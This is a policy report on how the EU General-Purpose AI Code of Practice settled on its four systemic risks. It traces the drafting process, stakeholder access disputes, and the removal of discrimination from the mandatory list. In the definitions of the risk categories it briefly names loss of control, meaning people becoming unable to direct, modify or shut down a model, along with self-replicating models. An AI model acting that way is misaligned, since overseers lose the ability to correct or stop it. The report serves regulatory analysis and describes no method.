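# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Got Its List of Systemic Risks, and Whether Developers' Own Lists Grew

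## The AI Act's duty on systemic risk and the Code that spells it out

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that AI model developers can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security Chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to assess each of those models for four named risks and to look for others.

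The AI Act does not contain the Code's list of four systemic risks. The EU's institutions began work on the Act in April 2021 with AI products in mind, and its strictest rules still apply to particular uses of AI, such as in courts and schools. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since.

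### Which models the duty covers

The European Commission's page *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Under the working test in the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion adjustable parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation. There are exceptions, since a model can meet this test without qualifying or qualify without meeting it.

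Some general-purpose AI models are classed as having systemic risk, and these carry heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model can qualify in two ways. It can have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

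A provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, can challenge this presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

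The 10^25 threshold may not pick out the right models for long. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement that opens the chapter and appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add tests of capability. The Act provides for such changes, but the assumption also matters for the risk list, because the drafters were writing for a handful of large companies with money and specialist staff.

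### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) packs several conditions into one sentence, and most later disputes over the list go back to one or another of them.

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Both an unlikely catastrophe and a lesser harm that is almost certain can therefore count as risks.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a better model appears. Read strictly, the condition excludes even a serious danger if older, weaker models create it just as well. The experts who led the drafting called this condition the core component of the definition, and they wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties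 only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach, meaning roughly how widely people and businesses use them, or from an actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effect on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the effect need only be reasonably foreseeable, a regulator doesn't have to wait until someone is harmed. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, which have little to do with weapons or sabotage.

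Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the organisations that use those products. A flaw in one widely used model can turn up in thousands of products at once.

The broad range of protected interests supports an argument for a long list that includes bias, privacy and harm to democracy, while the narrow phrase "specific to" supports a short list of dangers that only the best models pose. Legal scholars have criticized the drafting. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the GPAI Code of Practice*, finds that using "high-impact" and "significant impact" in one definition confuses the source of a risk with the extent of its effects, and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the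 Act builds uncertainty about these models into the law as a flexible category instead of resolving it. Both criticisms imply that whoever wrote the Code would have considerable freedom to decide which risks the category included.

The Act gives some examples of systemic risks in recital 110. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but create no duties. Recital 110 mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists concerns that international approaches had already identified, including deliberate misuse, failures of human control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

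Three of the Code's four risks have a clear precedent in that recital. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is more loosely related to the recital's mention of disinformation. The recital also mentions bias and privacy, but the Code doesn't list either as a separate risk among the four.

### What the Act requires, and what it left to a code

Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Point (b), the duty that matters most for this report, requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It covers risks from a model's development as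 well as from its release and use, so it applies before the model is released.

Point (b) does not name any risks or prescribe a method. *Article 56*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, leaves both to codes of practice, which the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate". A code should cover, among other things, the type, nature and sources of the systemic risks at Union level, and measures to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. The European Commission's *Recital 116* is more ambitious about identifying the risks, stating that codes should help to establish a "risk taxonomy". Under both provisions, the AI Office is to take international approaches into account, which steered the drafters towards categories that governments and laboratories elsewhere already used.

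Article 56 is worded more weakly than the recital. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, need only "aim to ensure" that a code covers these issues, and the item on types of risk is qualified by "where appropriate". The law therefore did not strictly require the drafters to produce a closed list or one of a particular length. They did have to consider many interests, since Article 56 allows civil society, industry and academia to support the work and calls for due account of the needs of everyone concerned, "including affected persons".

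The Act also required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it was ten weeks late. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

### What signing changes

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security Chapter corresponds to Article 55. Companies may sign some chapters and not others, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter.

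The Code creates no obligations beyond the Act, as the European Commission stresses in its published Q&A on the final text. It gives signatories a recognised way to prove that they meet their existing obligations, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

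CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and Gardhouse and colleagues both call this benefit a "presumption of conformity". But under the law's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers get that presumption by complying with harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until such a standard is published, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. Signing the code makes compliance simpler to argue, but the Commission does not have to accept the argument.

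A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code's risk list therefore affects even companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta. If one of them ignored harmful manipulation, the comparison would reveal the omission and the company would have to explain it.

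A company may withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may change the list of systemic risks. A company is bound by a revised version only if it signs that version.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market from that day. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and the Commission had no power to punish anyone until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A package of amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026 postponed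 the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, but did not change the date on which these enforcement powers began.

### Safety frameworks and the four named risks

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it measures them, and what it will do as its models become more dangerous. In a typical framework, the developer sets capability thresholds in advance and tests each new model against them. For example, a model able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon would require certain protections.

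Developers wrote the first frontier safety frameworks before drafting of the Code began. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company chose its own risks and thresholds and could change them at will.

The Code turns this custom into a commitment. A signatory must adopt a Safety and Security Framework and notify the AI Office of it. The framework must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must give its reasons for each revision in a changelog. A second document, the Model Report, applies the framework to a particular model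 and justifies the decision to release it.

Companies still set their own tiers. They no longer have full freedom over which risks to consider, because Appendix 1.4 of the chapter specifies four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the danger that a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier to bring about or more destructive.
- Loss of control is the danger that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
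- Cyber offence is the danger that a model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the danger that a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe these four risks as a mandatory floor. The signatory also runs an open-ended search for other systemic risks that its model might pose. Official descriptions of the duty do not always match the four. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the risks that providers must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. That list omits weapons and includes fundamental rights,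 which the Code leaves to the open-ended search.

### The question of influence

Before the Code, each developer decided alone which risks to track. Outsiders then drew up a common list after consulting companies, campaigners, academics and governments. The question is whether that list widened what developers track or mostly recorded what the leading companies were already doing. CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter went far beyond industry practice, citing an assessment in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. But that finding is about testing, and a company can list a risk for years while hardly testing for it.

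The evidence on this question varies in strength. Records of the drafting show who had a chance to comment, but seldom whose comments changed the text. The successive drafts show when each risk was added or demoted. Public statements by companies, civil society and governments help to explain those changes, but they need to be read with caution because each group is arguing for its own interests. Legal analysis can establish what a signatory must do about a risk outside the four on the list, and studies of measurement can establish whether good tests exist for those four.

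Comparing developers' own frameworks from before and after July 2025 comes closest to showing whether EU rules made their lists of risks grow. But a new entry may have more to do with a more capable model than with those rules. The fullest evidence is in the Frameworks and Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office. The law protects the confidentiality of these documents, and the Code requires companies to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, so outsiders must rely on what companies choose to release and what the regulator's actions reveal.

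## Who drafted the Code and who was consulted

The AI Office began the drafting process on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. It invited AI companies, campaign groups, academics and others to apply to take part, and opened a public consultation at the same time. Independent experts were to turn the responses into a text by April 2025, but they finished in July.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) set the ground rules. All the participants formed a "plenary", which the AI Office split into four working groups. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three produced what became the Safety and Security Chapter. Working Group 2 covered identifying and assessing systemic risks, Working Group 3 covered technical safeguards, and Working Group 4 covered companies' internal risk management.

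Working Group 2 was responsible for the list of risks. Under the call, it was to detail the taxonomy "based on a proposal by the AI Office". The call doesn't describe the proposal, so it is hard to tell how much of the final list came from the AI Office's staff. The AI Office also chose the experts, decided who was eligible to take part and was to help judge whether the result was adequate. The Commission announced the later drafts as "written by independent experts". The experts do seem to have written the text, but the AI Office may have influenced the list more than that phrase suggests.

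### The experts who held the pen

A chair and two vice-chairs led each of the three groups on systemic risk. The news site IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted the Commission's introductions to them.

The chair and two vice-chairs of Working Group 2 had formal charge of the risk list. The chair, Matthias Samwald, studies AI in science and medicine at the Medical University of Vienna. One vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, was researching standards for the most advanced AI at Oxford and had earlier worked on algorithmic bias. The other, Alexander Zacherl, had helped set up the technical research team at the UK's AI Safety Institute and had worked at DeepMind before that.

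Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, chaired Working Group 3. The vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral student who had co-founded the UK institute while advising the British government. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former Member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4, with Markus Anderljung, a researcher on AI regulation, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student in technical AI governance.

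Several of the nine had worked on the dangers of the most advanced models, while only Ziosi's biography mentions research on bias. That may help explain why the final list includes weapons and loss of control but not discrimination. This is weak evidence, though, because a biography doesn't show what anyone argued for during the drafting.

The AI Office picked all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including the four for transparency and copyright, from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered by 25 August 2024. It looked for expertise, independence and the ability to run a large discussion, and sought a balance of gender and geography. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any interest connected with the Code. The AI Office said it might publish these declarations. The rule did not exclude people who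 had once worked for an AI company, such as Zacherl. The work was unpaid, although the AI Office expected a weekly commitment and some intensive periods.

Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, members of the European Parliament from three political groups, asked the Commission in writing how it was choosing the chairs and how the chairs could deliver an adequate code in so little time. The Commission had not replied when it announced the names about a week later, according to *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet, 2024). Voss's digital policy adviser had already called the choice of chairs "of paramount importance" in August (Zenner, 2024).

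### Who could take part

To join, a company needed existing or planned operations in the EU. A campaign group needed a presence there and had to show that it represented a wider set of people whom the Code would affect. The AI Office encouraged groups that could not show this to work through one that could. Academics and other individual experts needed only relevant expertise and could live anywhere. Every organisation also had to sign up to the EU's Transparency Register, its public list of lobbyists.

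Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals responded to the call, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). The AI Office held the opening plenary online on 30 September 2024 for eligible participants only, and nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

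Later totals vary. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) reported over 1,000 stakeholders in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), while Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) put the number at more than 1,400. Such counts tend to mix people with organisations, and one organisation could have several representatives. The totals therefore don't show how many separate interests took part, or how many participants did more than sign up.

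The Commission's announcements name the kinds of participants but don't give a number for each. The best available breakdown is in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They report that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. About 350 of these were rights groups, representatives of European companies and small businesses, academics and others who were not model providers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the providers invited to special workshops, which implies a little over thirty providers in all, or less than a tenth of the organisations.

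### The rounds of written comment

People could submit written comments in four rounds. The chairs gave the number of submissions for the first three in their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Text open for comment | Dates | Length | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 30 July to 18 September 2024 | 50 days | 427 |
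| First draft | 14 to 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 to 30 March 2025 | 19 days | Not in the chairs' count, which they published as this round opened |

The first three rounds received 1,117 submissions in total, but this is not a count of separate contributors, because the same organisation could write in each round. The consultation's closing date comes from VdA, a law firm with two lawyers among the independent experts who took part.

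The AI Office had planned to share the first draft in the week of 4 November, but it came out on 14 November. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November and the plenary met on 22 November, which left six more days for written comments. The full comment period for the second draft was almost twice as long as for the first, but it ran through Christmas and New Year. Working Group 2 met to discuss that draft on 15 January, the day written comments closed, so an organisation that wanted to hear the chairs explain the risk list before commenting would have had to write its response that day.

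The chairs were also short of time, with three weeks to deal with 354 submissions on the first draft and publish the second. In the opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they cited this "short timeframe" as a reason for focusing on clarifications and detail. They then took eight weeks over the third draft, which appeared about three weeks later than planned.

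The Commission called this the last drafting round when it released that draft (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). More than three months passed between the end of that round and the publication of the final Code on 10 July, the longest interval in the process and the one with the least public documentation.

### How comments reached the chairs

Participants commented on the first draft through the European AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a long online form. Each organisation could submit one response. Respondents gave each measure in the draft one of four ratings, from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be", and could then explain their choice and suggest improvements.

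Each answer box in the section on the risk taxonomy allowed 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, compared with 2,000 characters in the sections on transparency and copyright. In the taxonomy section, the AI Office asked what should make a risk systemic, which risks the chairs should add to the main list first, and how the list should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. These questions are difficult to answer in 80 words. Respondents could attach longer documents, but the limit probably favoured organisations with the staff to write a separate paper.

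The form also required respondents to identify themselves as one of eleven types, such as model provider, academic or rightsholder organisation, so the AI Office could have compared what each type wanted. But it promised to keep the responses confidential, and researchers who want to study them have had to request them. Gorwa, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, requested the responses to the 2024 consultation under the EU's law on access to documents. Another request on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, seeks lists of the organisations and experts who took part in each round.

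Participants gave live input mainly in working-group meetings. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission said that participants gave verbal feedback, put questions to the chairs and answered the chairs' questions in interactive polls. Participants who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory described more restrictive meetings. They said they submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool, and others voted on them. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though some sources said it sidestepped controversial ones. Ordinary participants could not unmute themselves or post comments, and they had to apply for a slot to speak about a document, sometimes before they had seen it. Both accounts could be true if only a few selected speakers gave verbal feedback.

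Model providers also met the chairs separately. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission announced that providers would meet the chairs on 23 October 2024 and could "discuss directly" with them in each of the four drafting rounds. The chairs would ask questions based, for instance, on the companies' consultation responses. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which lets attendees use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised all participants high-level minutes, but under that rule even complete minutes would not show which company had made a particular request.

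The first workshop also let providers discuss systemic risks directly with the drafters before there was a draft for others to react to. In *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the Commission named this workshop and the public consultation, which was open to anyone, as two sources for the first draft.

Governments and legislators met the chairs separately. On 27 November 2024, the chairs presented the first draft to a steering group of the AI Board, with experts from all 27 member states. They addressed the full Board on 10 December and a working group from two committees of the European Parliament the next day. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on the drafting process, lists further meetings with the steering group in January and March 2025 and mentions observers from public bodies around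 the world. These records give dates and attendees, but not what any government asked for.

The AI Office hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments before they went into the drafting. If so, the chairs may sometimes have worked from the consortium's summaries instead of the original comments.

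### The dispute over access

In an investigation published on 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process and had used them to weaken the Code. They relied on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their conclusions are predictable, but much of what they reported about the procedure matches the AI Office's documents.

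The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the July 2024 call, which offered providers workshops as well as a place in the plenary.

The AI Act itself gives the Commission a better defence. Article 56(3), which MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes, allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, industry and academia "may support the process". Lawmakers had given providers a stronger role from the start. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement may have been a compromise, in which the AI Office included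 civil society, which it did not have to do, and gave providers direct access in return.

Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That was correct by number of organisations. But a campaign group with one or two people following the whole process, who could not unmute themselves, had less opportunity to persuade a chair than a company with a policy team and a seat in a workshop.

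The investigators also found that other participants lacked basic information. Their sources said the AI Office had not distributed the minutes of the provider workshops, although in December 2024 the Commission was still saying that all participants would receive them. If the sources are right, other participants could not answer the arguments the companies made there. The AI Office had said only that it might publish participants' names. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individuals but did not receive one, which made it harder to find allies.

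Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, by which time the chairs had already dropped illegal discrimination from the mandatory risks. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers had told participants to expect only minor changes. In *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for that workshop and praised their openness throughout. In March, before the investigation appeared, the chairs wrote that they strove to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

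The contractors were a second point of dispute. Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Accenture, which sells generative AI services, bought Intellera in April 2024. The think tank's corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera in June 2025. They argued that a vested commercial interest should have ruled both firms out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem even where they are legal. The published evidence establishes the ties but includes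 no example of a summary that distorted someone's comments.

On 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, in the months after the last public round, the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, and Amin Oueslati works on EU rules at The Future Society, a non-profit. They did not say how they knew. If they were right, this access was probably more useful to the companies than any of the workshops, because they could respond to wording that others had not seen.

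None of this shows who changed the risk list. The AI Office had asked the chairs to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into effect convincingly, which left them wide discretion. Its call did not require them to explain why they accepted or rejected comments. Google and Microsoft come closest to a traceable influence. Their lobbying papers used identical wording to ask that illegal discrimination become an optional risk, and the next draft made it one. But the chairs could have made that change for their own legal reasons, or because others had made the same request in confidential responses.

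### The chairs' closing statement

The nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security Chapter published a joint statement (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) with the final Code. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not identify them or explain how they settled on four risks.

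Most of the statement concerns what the Commission should do next. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. This was more precise than in March, when the third draft referred only to a "small number" of models and providers, which the chairs thought then was supported by information from the AI Office. By July they stressed that they had repeatedly stated the figure in public and to the AI Office. If they were right, more than half of the thirty or so providers with access to the workshops would not have had to follow the chapter. The chairs also wanted companies that modify someone else's model to be responsible only for their modifications.

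The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders, and allowing emergency updates in very rare cases. They also asked for a channel for whistleblowers to report directly to the AI Office, and for more cooperation with regulators abroad.

They were most critical of the AI Office's resources. They praised its staff but said there were too few, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They recommended higher pay and faster hiring, following the example of the UK institute that two of the nine had helped build. Urgent deadlines took up so much staff time, they wrote, that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They proposed a dedicated foresight unit to do this. The AI Office can revise the list of systemic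 risks, so having too few people watching for new dangers could also delay additions to the list.

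## How the risk list changed from draft to draft

The second and third drafts include the chairs' notes on what they had changed, which supply part of the explanation missing from their closing statement. The chairs shortened the list twice. In December 2024 they merged automated AI research into a broader risk about human oversight, and in March 2025 they removed discrimination. The final text names the four risks that remained.

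| Risk | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named, under its old title | Named |
| Automated AI research and development | Named | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Part of "loss of control" | Part of "loss of control" |
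| Persuasion and manipulation | Named, with disinformation | Named, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Named, as "harmful manipulation" | Named, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Off the list; an example among "other types of risks" | Off the list; an example for the open-ended search |
| Total named | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

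The list had its final four names by March, although the chairs kept rewriting the descriptions until July. Any private access in the months after the last public round, which Nemitz and Oueslati alleged, therefore removed no risk from the list and at most affected the wording.

### Six risks and a request for criteria

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) said signatories would "treat the following as systemic risks" and gave six short entries. Cyber offence meant "offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation". The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covered science with both peaceful and military uses that could enable weapons attacks. Loss of control had a single line about the inability to control powerful autonomous models. Automated AI research had its own entry because it could greatly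 speed up AI development and so lead to unpredictable new models. The entry on persuasion and manipulation was the broadest, covering disinformation, election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The last entry covered large-scale, illegal discrimination.

The chairs had not yet published a test for what belonged on the list. Another part of the draft described the "nature" of systemic risks by labeling them as intentional or unintentional, gradual or sudden, open or hidden, and minor and likely or grave and unlikely. Every risk fits somewhere on each of these scales, so they can't exclude anything. The chairs were still asking participants for criteria, in both the draft and the feedback form. They also asked which risks to add first, which suggests that they expected the list to grow.

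### The tests in the second draft

The European Commission published the second draft five weeks later, on 19 December. In it, the chairs set out three groups of "considerations" for identifying systemic risks.

One group repeated two conditions from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact. Another group concerned the harm itself. It might arrive too fast for existing defences, set off further harms, be very difficult or impossible to reverse, or come from a small number of people or events. The chairs called the remaining group "practice-oriented", and it had three parts:

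- **Coverage.** Major international frameworks recognise the risk sufficiently. The chairs gave four examples: the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an interim report from a United Nations advisory body, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.
- **Assessability.** Methods for assessing the risk exist or could reasonably be developed, and a model's provider can use them to learn something meaningful. The provider need not be able to reduce the risk.
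- **Established practice.** Existing work by some providers, scientists or "other entities" has demonstrated that aspects of the risk can be assessed.

The chairs described these as the considerations they had used to create the taxonomy. But every risk on the December list had already been on the list in November, when the chairs were still asking participants for criteria. Perhaps they had applied the tests informally and wrote them down later, or perhaps they fitted the tests to an existing list, which may have started from the AI Office's own proposal. They did not publish a score for any risk or say whether a risk had to pass every test.

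They also gave no specific reason for merging automated research into "loss of human oversight". They did write that they had clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" and belong in the analysis of risks. This probably explains the merger, since the ability to do AI research is a capability, and the second draft added it to a separate list of capabilities that signatories had to consider.

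### The AI Office's reservation

The AI Office inserted a note above the second draft's taxonomy. It wrote that "systemic risk" is a fundamental notion in the AI Act and that all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, must interpret it in the same way. It added that some of the selection criteria and the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

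The legal point is sound, because two companies with equally dangerous models have the same duty under Article 55, and it would be odd if a list in a voluntary document defined that duty for only the one that signed it. Moving the list to the guidelines would also have shifted control of it from the chairs, who drafted the Code, to the AI Office, which would have written the guidelines. The months of comments on the taxonomy would then have become advice to the Office.

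The note did not reappear in the third draft's taxonomy, and the list stayed in the Code. But the AI Office kept some influence over how the list is interpreted, because signatories to the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, recognise that the chapter is to be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

### How discrimination left the list

The entry on discrimination grew longer before it disappeared. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) had asked the chairs to drop the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal". In the second draft, the chairs kept both, attributed the risk to "model propensities", meaning tendencies in how a model behaves, and gave two examples. Organisations that widely used models for high-stakes automated decisions could illegally discriminate against large numbers of people, and developers who built applications on a model could pass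 its discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems. The entry excluded lawful expression and the intentional misuse of models.

In the same draft, the chairs warned that they might have left some things unchanged only because they had not addressed them yet, so that fuller entry did not necessarily show commitment.

The third draft moved discrimination to Appendix 1.2, "Other types of risks for potential consideration", and left it out of Appendix 1.1, the list of "selected types of systemic risk" that every signatory had to assess. Appendix 1.2 gave "risk to non-discrimination" as one example of a risk to fundamental rights, alongside risks to freedom of expression and privacy.

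In a note under the shorter list, published by the European Commission, the chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They emphasised that some risks they had previously considered were serious, but "better addressed" through the AI Act's chapters on AI systems or through other laws, such as those on data protection, digital services and digital markets. The note does not name discrimination, but that was the only one of December's five risks the chairs removed, so these reasons must apply to it.

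The argument from other laws works for the second draft's first example. An automated decision about a person's schooling, for example, is the kind of use that the Act's strictest rules address. The argument is weaker for the second example, a model that passes the same bias to thousands of products, because rules for each product would deal with the flaw one product at a time, while the developer could look for it once in the model.

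The same argument applies to harmful manipulation, which stayed on the list. The AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the third draft used the Commission's guidelines on those bans to explain what manipulation meant. The existence of another law therefore can't explain why one risk was dropped and the other kept. That leaves the chairs' other reason, that the list should contain only risks specific to the most advanced models.

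Critics replied that the Act treats discrimination as a systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites the examples in recital 110. But the recital creates no duties, and the Act's definition of systemic risk requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A lawyer could accept that discrimination is sometimes a systemic risk and still doubt that every provider must assess it for every model.

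Discrimination survives in several parts of the final appendices:

- Appendix 1.1 includes fundamental rights among five broad types of risk, and non-discrimination among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" in their open-ended search.
- Appendix 1.3, on the sources of systemic risk, lists "discriminatory bias" as a model propensity. It also lists two items that were not in the March draft: capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and disregard for those rights as a form of misalignment with human values.
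- Appendix 1.4, which contains the four specified risks, mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics" under harmful manipulation. Protected characteristics are traits such as ethnicity, religion or disability.

Only the third of these places is part of a risk that every signatory must assess, and it covers a narrow case. It could apply to a model that helped a fraudster exploit people because of their religion, but not to one that marked down job applicants because of their religion, since that model would not be manipulating anyone.

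### Which tests survived

The third draft also removed the practice-oriented tests. The chairs explained that these considerations "may be subject to change" and might depend on the context of individual signatories. This reasoning makes some sense for a company looking for further risks, because one laboratory may be able to assess risks that another cannot. It is weaker for the common list, which the chairs drew up once for everyone.

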